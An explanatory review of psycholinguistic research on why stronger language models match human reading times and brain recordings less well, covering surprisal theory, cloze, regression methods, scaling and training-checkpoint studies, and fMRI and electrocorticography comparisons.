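# Why stronger language models diverge from human expectations

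## How are a language model's expectations compared with a reader's?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. In studies up to about 2021, models that predicted text more accurately also better explained how long people take to read each word. Oh and Linzen (2026) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this relation has reversed since about 2022, and newer, more powerful models match human reading times less well.

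### Surprisal and perplexity

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one may become several. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) gives the example of "carpet", which might be split into "car" and "pet". At each position, a neural network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its internal weights in small steps to lower the negative log-probability of the next token (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024, *Large-scale cloze evaluation*). The training target is the text itself, and the procedure uses no data about readers.

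Psychologists also use this negative log-probability, which is called surprisal. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ P(word | preceding text), measured in bits. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of 0, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word with probability 1/4 therefore has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with probability 1/1024 has 10. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their surprisals add. If "car" has probability 1/64 in some context and "pet" has probability 1/16 after "car", then "carpet" has a surprisal of 6 + 4 = 10 bits.

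Perplexity summarizes a model's surprisals over a whole text. It is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits per token. Four tokens with surprisals of 2, 10, 1 and 3 bits average 4 bits, which gives a perplexity of 16. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among 16 equally likely tokens. A stronger predictor has lower perplexity on the same text. Because the average is per token, perplexities are most comparable between models that split the text into tokens in the same way.

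### Surprisal theory

The idea that reading effort follows surprisal is older than today's language models. *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) used a grammar with rule frequencies taken from a sample of newspaper text. Its parser keeps every analysis of the sentence that fits the words so far and adds up their probabilities. Each new word rules out some analyses. The word's surprisal is the logarithm of the total before it divided by the total after it. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the total drops more than tenfold at "fell", where English speakers stumble.

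Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same formula in a different way. Levy treated comprehension as maintaining a probability distribution over possible interpretations, and difficulty as how much a new word changes that distribution. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, gives the size of the change. Suppose the interpretations compatible with the next word hold a quarter of the total probability before it arrives. The word eliminates the rest, and each surviving interpretation becomes four times as probable. The relative entropy is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which equals the surprisal of a word with probability 1/4.

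This identity holds no matter what the interpretations consist of. Levy therefore called surprisal a "causal bottleneck": grammar, meaning and context affect a word's difficulty only through their effect on the word's probability. Two systems that assign the same probabilities predict the same reading difficulty, even if they work differently inside. This is the theoretical justification for replacing Hale's grammar with a neural network.

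Surprisal theory also predicts that reading effort grows by a constant amount per bit, so a drop in probability from 1/100 to 1/1,000 should add as much effort as a drop from 1/10 to 1/100. On the main rival account, readers prepare in advance for words they expect, so effort falls linearly as probability rises, and the difference between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 should be too small to notice. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, found the logarithmic relationship that surprisal theory predicts across six orders of magnitude of estimated probability. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, using six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points.

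*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) estimated a slowdown of 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit of surprisal in every language it examined. At that rate, a 10-bit word takes 16 to 32 milliseconds longer to read than a 2-bit word. This effect is small compared with the ordinary variation in reading times. Some researchers also doubt that surprisal is the right link between probability and effort.

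### What researchers record from readers

Researchers can't directly measure how probable a reader finds the next word. They infer it from signs of effort, which differ in what they reflect.

In self-paced reading, a participant presses a key to reveal words one at a time, and a computer logs the time between presses. This method blurs the timing of slowdowns. In Smith and Levy's 2013 data, the slowdown from an unexpected word began on the next word and lasted through the third word after the unexpected one, a lag psychologists call spillover. With eye tracking, the slowdown began on the unexpected word itself and reached no further than the next one. The total slowdown across all affected words was nearly identical for the two methods.

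Eye tracking yields several measures per word. First-pass duration is the time from when the eyes enter a word from the left until they leave it in either direction. Go-past duration runs from the same moment until the eyes move past the word to the right, including any time spent going back over earlier text. If a reader looks at a word for 250 milliseconds, jumps back to an earlier phrase for 400, returns for 150 and then reads on, the first-pass duration is 250 milliseconds and the go-past duration is 800. Readers also skip many words. Wilcox and colleagues record a skipped word as a reading time of zero, while other researchers drop it from the data.

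The Maze task is less natural than ordinary reading but more tightly controlled. At each step, the participant sees two words, only one of which can continue the sentence, and researchers measure how long the participant takes to choose it.

Two further methods record brain activity. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the N400, a voltage change about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which is larger when the word is less expected. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the supply of oxygenated blood, which follows neural activity by several seconds. It shows fairly well where in the brain a response occurs, but the responses to neighbouring words overlap.

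### Why a model stands in for the reader

A more direct way to measure expectation is to have people guess. In the cloze task, which dates from 1953, participants see the opening of a sentence and continue it. The share who give a particular word is its cloze probability. Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, collected guesses from 134 students for 300 four-word openings. After "In the winter and", 40 per cent of the responses were "spring", 32 per cent "summer" and 19 per cent "fall". In a trillion-word sample of web text, the same opening continues with "spring" 66 per cent of the time, "summer" 4.2 per cent and "fall" 2.3 per cent.

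The students' guesses differed systematically from the text. They were spread more evenly over the options and favoured familiar words and words associated with the opening, as "fall" is with "winter". The task may have caused this, since it is untimed and lets people reflect. But when 38 other students read some of these sentences at their own pace, cloze probabilities helped to explain their reading times beyond what the web statistics explained, and the web statistics added nothing beyond the cloze probabilities. Smith and Levy regarded this as preliminary evidence that part of the difference comes from readers' actual expectations. If so, a model can diverge from readers just by learning the statistics of text accurately.

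For improbable words, though, cloze is nearly useless. The reading datasets that Nair and Oh used have about 40 to 90 responses per context. With 40 responses, the smallest share above zero is 2.5 per cent. A word with a true probability of 1 in 100 has about a two-in-three chance of never appearing, and a word at 1 in a million will almost certainly not appear, so both will usually score zero. Yet their surprisals differ by 13 bits, which is more than the difference between the 1-in-100 word and a certain word. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, 13 bits corresponds to a difference of roughly 27 to 53 milliseconds in reading time.

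Zero also has no logarithm, so researchers must add a small amount to every count before they can compute surprisal from cloze. Under the correction that Nair and Oh adopted, a word that none of 40 respondents produced receives a probability of 1/240, or a surprisal of 7.9 bits, whether it was unlikely or close to absurd. More respondents would help, but Shain and colleagues estimate that cloze would need millions of responses for each context to reach the precision of a statistical language model. Most words in running text would need their own set of responses.

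Researchers use language models as a stand-in for readers' expectations because a model can supply a probability for any word in any context with little effort. Smith and Levy (2013) used a trigram model, which estimates a word's probability mainly from counts of three-word sequences. They said they were not claiming that people predict this way; they needed only a workable proxy for readers' subjective probabilities. Later neural models used longer contexts and generalized better to word sequences absent from the training text. Researchers still had to assume that the model's probabilities approximate the reader's own, as Giulianelli, Malagutti and colleagues (2024) state in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*.

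Nair and Oh compared cloze with the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. On four of six reading measures, adding GPT-2's surprisal to cloze improved the prediction of reading times, while adding cloze to GPT-2's surprisal did not. They then replaced GPT-2's exact probabilities with estimates like those cloze provides. For each context, they drew as many random words from the model as there had been human responses and computed surprisal from the counts. With these estimates, GPT-2 no longer had an advantage over cloze. A good part of its original advantage therefore came from the finer resolution of its probabilities, which is not evidence that its expectations are closer to a reader's than other people's guesses are.

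### The regression comparison

Researchers compare models with readers using texts and records of people reading them. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) uses two collections that are common in this field. The Natural Stories Corpus contains self-paced reading times from 181 people on ten stories totaling about 10,000 words, with about 770,000 usable observations. The Dundee Corpus contains eye-tracking records from only ten people, but each read 67 newspaper editorials totaling about 51,500 words, which gives about 195,000 observations.

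The analysis begins with a baseline regression, an equation that predicts reading times from properties known to affect them apart from any expectation about the next word:

reading time = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × position + b₃ × frequency + error

Length is the number of characters in the word, position is the word's place in its sentence, and frequency is how common the word is in the language, usually on a logarithmic scale. Fitting finds the coefficients that make the observed reading times most probable.

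Next, the researchers run a language model over the same text, compute the surprisal of every word, and fit a second regression with one extra term, b₄ × surprisal. Each regression assigns the reading times a likelihood, which is higher when the times are closer to its predictions. The gain is the second regression's log-likelihood minus the baseline's, and it is the usual measure of how well a language model fits human data. To rank several language models, researchers keep the reading times and the baseline fixed and compute the gain using each model's surprisals.

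The gains are small. Wilcox and colleagues report average gains between 0.012 and 0.040 per word across their eleven languages, for a multilingual model and first-pass reading. In natural logarithms, the fuller regression makes a typical reading time about 1 to 4 per cent more probable. Over thousands of words, these differences add up to a clear result. Some studies report the average per word and others the sum over a dataset, so the raw figures from two papers can seldom be compared directly.

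Word frequency is the most important baseline term. Rare words take longer to read in any context and tend to have high surprisal, so a regression that omits frequency can attribute to surprisal a slowdown that rarity alone would explain. Wilcox and colleagues and Nair and Oh include frequency. Oh and Schuler's main comparison omits it, but an earlier study of four GPT-2 models by Oh and other colleagues included it and found the same ranking. Wilcox and colleagues also add the properties of the two preceding words to account for spillover, while Nair and Oh leave these out, partly because one of their datasets has cloze responses for only one word per sentence. Both teams evaluate each regression on held-out data, which guards against overfitting.

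A higher gain shows that a model's surprisals rise and fall with human effort in a way that the baseline does not already capture, but not that the model's probabilities are the right size. The slope b₄ is estimated from the data, so if one model's surprisals were exactly half another's on every word, the slope would double and the two gains would be equal. A stronger predictor loses fit only when its surprisals shrink unevenly, more on some words than the reading times warrant. A model that predicted every word with certainty would give each a surprisal of zero, and a predictor that never varies cannot improve a regression. Some decline is therefore inevitable as models approach perfect prediction, and the empirical question is how early it starts and on which words.

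A high gain also does not show that a model and a reader form their expectations by similar means. If reading effort depends only on the probabilities, as in Levy's bottleneck, then it cannot reveal what produced them. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compare GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, two models of similar size whose final probabilities correlated at 0.92 on a large set of sentence completions. Both networks process text in a series of layers, and the researchers extracted a provisional prediction after each one. The probabilities climbed gradually in Pythia but shifted abruptly at the last layer in GPT-2, so the two models reached very similar results by different computations. Neither model tracked people especially closely, and the best correlation with human cloze probabilities was about 0.45.

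A low gain can also have more than one explanation. Wilcox and colleagues point out that a gain of zero can mean that surprisal has no reliable relation to reading times, or that the chosen regression cannot express the shape of the relation.

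## Do better next-word predictors fit human reading times worse?

Early evidence suggested that better next-word predictors fit human reading times better. In *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) compared seven language models on the Dundee Corpus and found that the gain from adding surprisal rose steadily as perplexity fell. Since 2021, researchers have found the opposite among stronger models, first in Japanese and then in English. The English findings are consistent with a single curve, in which the fit to reading times improves and then worsens as perplexity falls, but the evidence from other languages is less consistent.

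### When better predictors fit better

Goodkind and Bicknell's seven models were all trained on about 0.8 billion words of news text. Four were n-gram models, which estimated a word's probability from counts of word sequences two to five words long. One was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The other two blended the LSTM's probabilities with those of the five-word model.

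The weakest model, which used pairs of words, had a perplexity of 291 and raised the log-likelihood of about 290,000 first-pass durations by 151. The best blend had a perplexity of 73 and raised it by 284. A straight line relating perplexity to this gain accounted for 94 per cent of the variation among the seven models. Only the LSTM on its own clearly departed from the line. Its perplexity was far lower than the five-word model's (113 against 169), but its gain was barely higher (231 against 228).

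Language models in 2018 were still much worse than people at predicting upcoming words, and Goodkind and Bicknell wanted to know whether this distorted research on surprisal. They were reassured to find that the estimated slowdown per unit of surprisal was the same for the best and worst models, and that only the precision of the fit improved. As long as every model predicted words less well than people do, better prediction could also bring a model closer to human readers.

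Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, extended the comparison to more than two dozen models and three English datasets. They trained n-gram models, LSTMs, networks that also learned from grammatically annotated sentences, and Transformers, the design behind most of today's large language models. Models with lower perplexity again fit reading times better. The relation was statistically significant for three of the four training set sizes and narrowly missed significance for the largest, 42 million tokens (p = 0.07). Among the neural models, fit improved faster as perplexity fell, with no sign of levelling off.

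Perplexity did not fully explain how well models fit reading times. On the Dundee Corpus, n-gram models trained on the smaller text samples had about twice the perplexity of the neural models but fit the reading times better. After controlling for perplexity, Wilcox and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's score on 34 tests of English syntax and its fit to reading times.

### The reversal

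Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, trained 111 models in English and 111 in Japanese, varying the design, the amount of text and the number of training updates. In English, on the Dundee Corpus, the rank correlation between perplexity and gain in fit to reading times was −0.87, where −1 would mean that a stronger predictor always fit better. In Japanese, the correlation was −0.68 among models with a perplexity above 400. Below 400 it was 0.53, so the stronger predictors tended to fit worse. The best-fitting Japanese model was an LSTM trained on a tenth of the available text for 1,000 updates, compared with 100,000 in the longest training runs.

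Kuribayashi and colleagues looked for the cause in the Japanese language. Reading effort varies more from phrase to phrase within a Japanese sentence than from word to word within an English one, and they argued that training a model for low perplexity flattens this variation in its surprisals. Their Japanese evidence was limited to 6,009 gaze durations on 218 sentences, compared with 214,955 durations in English. It was reasonable at the time to treat Japanese as a special case.

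The English reversal emerged from a follow-up analysis in *Comparison of Structural Parsers and Neural Language Models as Surprisal Estimators* (2022). Oh, Clark and Schuler were mainly evaluating their own parser, but they also compared the four sizes of GPT-2. The smallest model fit reading times best, and the fit declined with each increase in size. The models share a basic design and the same training text, so neither could explain the ranking. But Oh and colleagues had only four models and did not test the trend for statistical significance.

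Shain and colleagues found a similar result in a 2022 preprint of their study of the logarithmic relationship. GPT-2 Small predicted reading times substantially better than GPT-3, a model about a thousand times larger, according to de Varda and Marelli's *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling* (2023).

Oh and Schuler then tested the trend on 17 models. They added five models from EleutherAI's GPT-Neo family and eight from Meta's OPT family to the four GPT-2 models. The models range from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. They computed each model's surprisals on the Natural Stories and Dundee texts, then measured the gain on half of the self-paced reading times and half of the go-past durations.

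In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model fit best, and each larger model fit worse than the one below it. Within a family, the gain fell almost linearly as the logarithm of perplexity fell. Five of the six lines, one for each family on each dataset, had a significant slope, in the opposite direction to the early studies. The exception was GPT-2 on Natural Stories (p = 0.07), where the line was fitted to only four points. If there were no real trend and the six tests were independent, five or more would be significant about twice in a million tries. The tests are not fully independent, because all three families were compared with the same two sets of readers, but chance is still a poor explanation.

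Comparisons between model families were less consistent. The smaller OPT models predicted text better than GPT-2 models of similar size, and they also fit reading times better. The likely reason is that OPT was trained on more text, about 180 billion tokens compared with 15 billion for GPT-2, by Oh and Schuler's estimate. But the GPT-Neo models, trained on about 247 billion tokens, fit no better than OPT. Oh and Schuler therefore suggested that beyond a certain point the amount of training text matters less than the number of parameters, though their next study led them to a different conclusion.

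### A peak near two billion training tokens

Fully trained models from different families differ in size, training text and design. To separate these factors, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, used eight models from EleutherAI's Pythia suite, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same English text in the same order. EleutherAI also released checkpoints, copies of each model saved during training. Each training step covered 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covered about 300 billion.

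Oh and Schuler repeated the regression for the checkpoints. The fit rose early in training, peaked for most of the models at step 1,000, and then declined. Step 1,000 comes after about two billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the full run. At the peak, a model's size had no systematic relation to its fit. By the end of training, the eight models were in strict order, with the smallest fitting best and the largest worst. The ranking that Oh and Schuler had earlier found among finished models therefore develops during training. They concluded that large models fit poorly mainly because they are trained on so much text, and that limited capacity keeps smaller models from learning the excessively accurate predictions that hurt the fit. They suspected that these predictions mostly concern nouns and adjectives.

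The two billion figure is approximate. The neighbouring checkpoints come from steps 512 and 2,000, so the true peak could lie anywhere between about one and four billion tokens. Oh and Schuler also left word frequency out of their baseline and acknowledge that including it might move the peak. At the peak, the models had processed more than ten times as much text as a typical English-speaking child has experienced by the age of 12, which Oh and Linzen estimate is at most 100 million words.

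In a second experiment, Oh and Schuler trained eight smaller models for 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens. The largest had the same dimensions as the smallest Pythia model. The two largest again fit reading times best at step 1,000. For some of the smallest, the fit peaked at around step 2,000 and then levelled off instead of declining. At the end of training, a tiny two-layer model fit best. Smaller models predicted the next word too poorly to fit as well, while larger ones fit worse despite predicting better.

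When Oh and Schuler plotted fit to reading times against the logarithm of perplexity, models of different sizes fell on one continuous curve. A small model and a large one that predict the text equally well also fit reading times about equally well. Size and training therefore seem to affect fit mainly by changing how accurately a model predicts text. This result covers only one model design and one body of training text, and the contrast between OPT and GPT-2 suggests that other training text can shift the curve.

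### How the curve reconciles the English studies

The English studies that reported a better fit from better predictors used models trained on less than a billion words, while the studies that reported a worse fit used models trained well past the point where the fit peaks.

| Study | Training text | Fit of stronger predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Goodkind and Bicknell | about 0.8 billion words | better |
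| Wilcox and colleagues, 2020 | up to 42 million tokens | better |
| Kuribayashi and colleagues, English models | up to about 114 million tokens | better |
| Oh and colleagues, GPT-2 | about 15 billion tokens | worse |
| Oh and Schuler, 17 models | about 15 to 247 billion tokens | worse |

The table alone is weak evidence, since the earlier models also differed in design and several were not neural networks. The Pythia result is stronger evidence because the fit rises and then falls as a single model trains, while its design and the readers stay the same. Oh and Linzen reproduced the analysis for their 2026 review and found the same rise and fall on both English datasets.

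The Japanese result shows the same pattern but does not match the figure of two billion tokens. Kuribayashi and colleagues trained their models on at most about 146 million tokens of text, although the longest runs may have gone over that text many times.

### Evidence from other languages

Two studies from 2023 reached conclusions that seem to conflict, although both used MECO, a collection of eye-tracking data from people reading short encyclopedia-style texts in 13 languages.

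Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages*, trained eight models for each of 13 languages, 104 in all. Every model was a six-layer Transformer, and the training sets ranged from one million tokens to a billion or all the available text. The gain in this study reflects both surprisal and how uncertain the model was before the word appeared. Models trained on a million tokens usually gave no gain. Stronger predictors fit first-pass durations significantly better in 11 of the languages, but the relation was not significant in Finnish or German.

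The researchers say their best models were far weaker than the ones that had shown a decline in fit in English. The study therefore shows that, among weaker models in many languages, better prediction comes with a better fit to reading times, but it does not test whether the fit declines as models get stronger.

De Varda and Marelli tested stronger models on ten of the same languages. They used four versions of XGLM, a multilingual Transformer, with 564 million to 4.5 billion parameters. Their three eye-tracking measures were first fixation duration (the length of the first single look at a word), first-pass duration, and total reading time (the sum of all looks at the word, including later returns).

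The smallest model fit first fixations best on average, and the fit generally declined with size. First-pass durations showed a similar pattern, though the two smallest models were close. The model with 1.7 billion parameters fit total reading time best. De Varda and Marelli suggest that early measures mostly reflect recognizing a word, which a simple model can capture, while later measures also reflect integrating the word into the sentence, where a larger model may help.

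This explanation is tentative because it rests on only four models. It also seems at odds with the English results, since go-past duration includes rereading and still showed the decline. But first-pass time makes up most of go-past duration, as Michaelov and Levy (2026) point out in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, so the English decline is weak evidence about later stages of reading.

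Together, the two MECO studies support the curve. Small models fit the reading data better as they improved, while larger models fit early measures worse as they grew. The support is indirect because one study trained a separate set of models for each language, the other used multilingual models, and neither followed a single model through both phases.

### A controlled test in Chinese

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, followed individual models through training. They built five Chinese models on Pythia's design, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same 30 billion tokens of web text and analysed 40 of its checkpoints. They compared the models with three eye-tracking datasets: GECO-CN, in which 30 people read a detective novel; HKP, in which 98 people read news reports; and the Chinese part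 of MECO, in which 39 people read encyclopedia-style passages.

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the boundaries of a model's tokens often don't match the word boundaries in the reading data. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared tokens and words over the shortest stretches of text that started and ended at a boundary in both. Two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal on Chinese reading, but Zhu and colleagues found that surprisal improved the regression at every checkpoint of every model, on all three datasets.

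The effect of size depended on the dataset. The table gives the gain for total reading time, averaged over checkpoints from about 12 billion tokens onward.

| Reading data | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN (novel) | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP (news) | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO (encyclopedia) | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Because these gains are sums, they can be compared only within a row. On the novel, each larger model fit better than the one before, though the last increase in size added little. On the news reports, the fit peaked at 160 million parameters and then dropped by about a fifth, but the largest model still fit better than the smallest. On the encyclopedia passages, the three smallest models were about equal, and the largest model's gain was less than a third of theirs.

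The results for early processing measures were partly different. For first fixations on the news reports, the gain fell with each increase in model size, from 135 for the smallest model to 78 for the largest. This agrees with de Varda and Marelli's finding that growth harms the fit to early measures most. On the encyclopedia passages, however, the gain fell by about two thirds or more on all three measures from the smallest model to the largest, so the distinction between early and late measures does not hold for every text.

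The checkpoints show that the decline began at different points for different texts. For total reading time, the 1.4-billion-parameter model fit the encyclopedia passages best after only about 0.17 billion tokens, and by the end of training it had lost 85 per cent of that gain. On the news reports, it peaked at about 2.5 billion tokens and then lost 24 per cent. On the novel, it peaked at about 13.5 billion tokens and lost only 3 per cent. The news peak is close to the English figure of two billion tokens, but that figure can't be a fixed property of Transformers, because the peak varied with the text within a single training run. This variation also makes the early Japanese peak less puzzling.

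Early in training, the larger models reached the highest gains of any model on the encyclopedia passages, but they later fell behind the smaller ones. This matches the Pythia result, in which larger size worsened the fit to reading times only after long training.

Zhu and colleagues could not explain why the datasets differ. Skimming of factual texts, which would loosen the link between expectation and eye movements, seems an unlikely cause. People read the encyclopedia passages most slowly, and skimming should weaken the fit of every model, not just the large ones. Genre may matter, since larger models kept their advantage only on the novel, the one story in the study. But with a single novel, the effect of genre can't be separated from the effects of that particular text and its readers. A model's similarity to n-gram statistics tracked the decline on the news reports and encyclopedia passages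 but did not explain the result for the novel. The steepest decline was also measured on the least text, 12 passages with fewer than 4,000 characters in total.

The Chinese results thus include both an exception to the English pattern and a confirmation of it. The detailed English studies by Oh and his colleagues used only two collections of texts, one of stories and one of newspaper editorials. Both showed a decline, but the Chinese results suggest that its timing and depth could differ considerably on other English texts.

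### The age of the models

Researchers can test only models that give them a probability for every word of a chosen text, which chat interfaces do not normally provide. To study the effect of training, they also need checkpoints from different stages of it, which few developers release. The English evidence for a decline therefore comes mostly from GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia, which are openly available and were released between 2019 and 2023. The comparison with GPT-3 is an exception because that model is not openly available, but it dates from the same period, having been released in 2020.

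More recent studies have tested new models without much increase in scale. Zhu and colleagues' largest Chinese model has 1.4 billion parameters. Michaelov and Levy tested 22 models from the Gemstone suite, released in 2025, the largest of which has 2 billion. Oh and Linzen give Llama 3 as an example of a model with superhuman knowledge. Meta trained it on as many as 15 trillion words, at least 50 times as much text as Pythia had. But Oh and Linzen's plot of the rise and fall uses the Pythia models.

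The claim that today's strongest models fit human reading times even less well is thus an extrapolation from these studies. It is plausible, since the fit was still getting worse at 66 billion parameters, the largest size Oh and Schuler tested. But Goodkind and Bicknell also found a strong trend among their seven models in 2018, and it reversed among the much stronger models that came later.

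## Do brain recordings and people's own guesses show the same divergence?

As models grow, their surprisals predict fMRI signals less well, the same divergence seen in reading times. But larger models predict the N400 better, and they come closer to people's answers in cloze tasks.

### Surprisal and fMRI

Oh, Clark and Schuler (2022), who found that the smallest GPT-2 model fit reading times best, also tested their small set of models on fMRI data and found no trend in either direction. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) repeated the test with 17 models from the three families that Oh and Schuler had compared on reading times.

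Lin and Schuler's larger dataset comes from 78 people who listened to the Natural Stories texts in a scanner. Every two seconds, the scanner recorded activity in the language network, a set of mostly left-hemisphere regions that respond selectively to language. Because the blood-oxygen response is delayed, Lin and Schuler spread each word's surprisal over time with a standard response curve. They fitted the regressions to half of the data and computed the log-likelihood on a held-out quarter. The log-likelihood fell significantly as the language models' number of parameters rose (p < 0.01).

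In the other dataset, people read short passages one sentence at a time. Eight people read 384 sentences and six read another 243; five people did both. The dataset has one brain response per sentence, which Lin and Schuler predicted from the surprisal of the sentence's last word. Larger models again fit the responses less well (p < 0.05), although the surprisal of one word is a crude measure of a sentence that stayed on the screen for four seconds.

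At reviewers' request, Lin and Schuler also averaged the responses across participants to get one value per sentence. The decline remained significant for the listeners (p < 0.05). For the readers, the trend was in the same direction but no longer significant. Lin and Schuler suggest that the 627 values left in the reading dataset after averaging were too few to detect the effect.

The fMRI decline is less regular than the decline in reading times, perhaps because fMRI data are noisier. The baseline regressions also omit word frequency, which could favour models whose surprisals follow frequency closely. Still, the result for the 78 listeners is fairly strong evidence that the divergence is not limited to reading times.

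### Internal vectors and the number of predictors

Many brain studies use a language model's internal representations instead of surprisal. Each layer of the model represents a word in context as a vector, a long list of numbers. Researchers fit a regression that gives every number its own weight, then test how well the weighted sum predicts brain activity for new text. With this method, larger models usually appear more brain-like. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity recover brain left lateralization* (2024) covers 28 models with 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters, and their fit to fMRI data rose linearly with the logarithm of model size.

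*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with electrocorticography. This method records from electrodes on the surface of the brain and tracks its activity much more closely in time than fMRI does. Ten people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers selected 160 electrodes that responded to language and predicted their signals from the vectors of models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters.

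The average correlation between predicted and actual signals rose with the logarithm of model size, then levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. Within the GPT-Neo models, which share the same training text, the larger ones predicted the signals significantly better than the smallest on about a third of the electrodes. Hong and colleagues suggest that the largest models learn rare patterns that hardly occur in a half-hour podcast.

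Larger models have an advantage in such comparisons that has nothing to do with the brain. The vectors in this study range from 768 numbers in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. A regression with more predictors has more opportunities to find a combination that works, even on new text. Hong and colleagues also kept each model's best result from any layer, which gives a model with 80 layers more chances than one with six.

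The researchers compressed every vector to its 50 most important dimensions so that each model had the same number of predictors. All the correlations dropped considerably, but larger models still did better. A reviewer of an earlier version, *Scale matters*, noted that the drop seemed greater for larger models and asked whether the plateau was really a decline beyond 13 billion parameters. The reviewer later accepted the researchers' response, but the published study still reports a decline for the largest OPT model, with 66 billion parameters.

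In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) also compared models using vectors of equal length, compressing each model's to 100 dimensions. They used fMRI data from 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. For English, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 reached 85 per cent of the highest score that the noise in the data allowed, and a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 reached 75 per cent.

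But those two models also differ in their training text, which can matter more than size. Baichuan2 has the same size and design as LLaMA-2 but was trained mainly on Chinese. It reached 85 per cent for Chinese, compared with 50 per cent for LLaMA-2, but only 59 per cent for English. A ranking of models on English brain data therefore partly reflects how much English they were trained on.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data More Poorly*, measured the advantage of longer vectors directly. They tested eight untrained Pythia models, with vectors of 512 to 5,120 numbers, on three datasets of reading times and two of fMRI signals. An untrained model has random weights and has learned nothing about language, yet the larger models fit the human data better on four of the five datasets.

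They then removed this advantage. For each model, they predicted the human data from the untrained version's vectors, then tested how well the trained version's vectors predicted the remaining errors. If larger models gained more from training, they should have predicted these errors better. Instead, the fit fell significantly as model size increased on all three reading datasets and on the fMRI data from the 78 listeners. On the fMRI data from sentence readers, it fell slightly but not significantly.

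We can learn little from the sentence-reading result because the regressions had more predictors (at least 512) than training sentences (about 308 or 195 per person). An ordinary regression can then match its training data exactly, whatever the predictors mean, which leaves almost no errors for the trained model to explain.

The method may also overcorrect on the other datasets. A larger untrained model explains more of the human data, including some that its trained version would also have explained, so less remains to be credited to training. Compressing the vectors keeps the dimensions that vary most, but may discard ones that matter for the brain. The two controls lead to opposite conclusions about size, and neither is clearly right. Lin and colleagues do show that a better fit from longer vectors is not, by itself, evidence that a larger model processes language more like a person.

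### Knowledge of language and knowledge of the world

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, dealt with unequal vector lengths by choosing 128 units from every model. Neuroscientists locate a person's language network by finding the regions that respond more to sentences than to material such as lists of non-words. The researchers applied the same kind of test to each model and kept the most language-selective units. They compared eight Pythia models (14 million to 6.9 billion parameters), at 34 checkpoints in each model's training, with five sets of brain recordings, four from fMRI and one from electrocorticography.

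They also tested each regression on stories or topics left out of its training data. When sentences from the same passage appear in both the training and test data, a regression can use their shared context. On one fMRI dataset, holding out whole topics halved the trained models' scores.

With the number of units fixed at 128, larger models did not fit the brain data better. Among the fully trained models, the average fit declined from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. The ranking changed little with 1,024 or 4,096 units.

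During training, the fit of the models' internal units to brain activity stayed near its untrained level for about the first 128 million tokens. It then rose sharply, peaked between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined. The match between the models' surprisals and reading times peaked at a similar point but got worse with further training, while the fit to brain activity mostly held steady. In the larger models, the two measures were negatively correlated late in training.

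AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the brain results with two groups of language tests. Two tests measured knowledge of linguistic rules, for example by checking whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Six others measured world knowledge and reasoning about physical, social and everyday situations. The models learned most of the rules within about 4 billion tokens, but their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving throughout training. Their fit to brain activity followed their knowledge of the rules significantly more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning.

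The researchers conclude that the language network mainly encodes the structure of language, and that knowledge and reasoning depend more on other parts of the brain. This agrees with studies of patients who lost their language to brain damage but can still reason and do mathematics. The training curves are weaker evidence, because any ability that improves early in training and then levels off will track a brain score that does the same, even if the two are unrelated.

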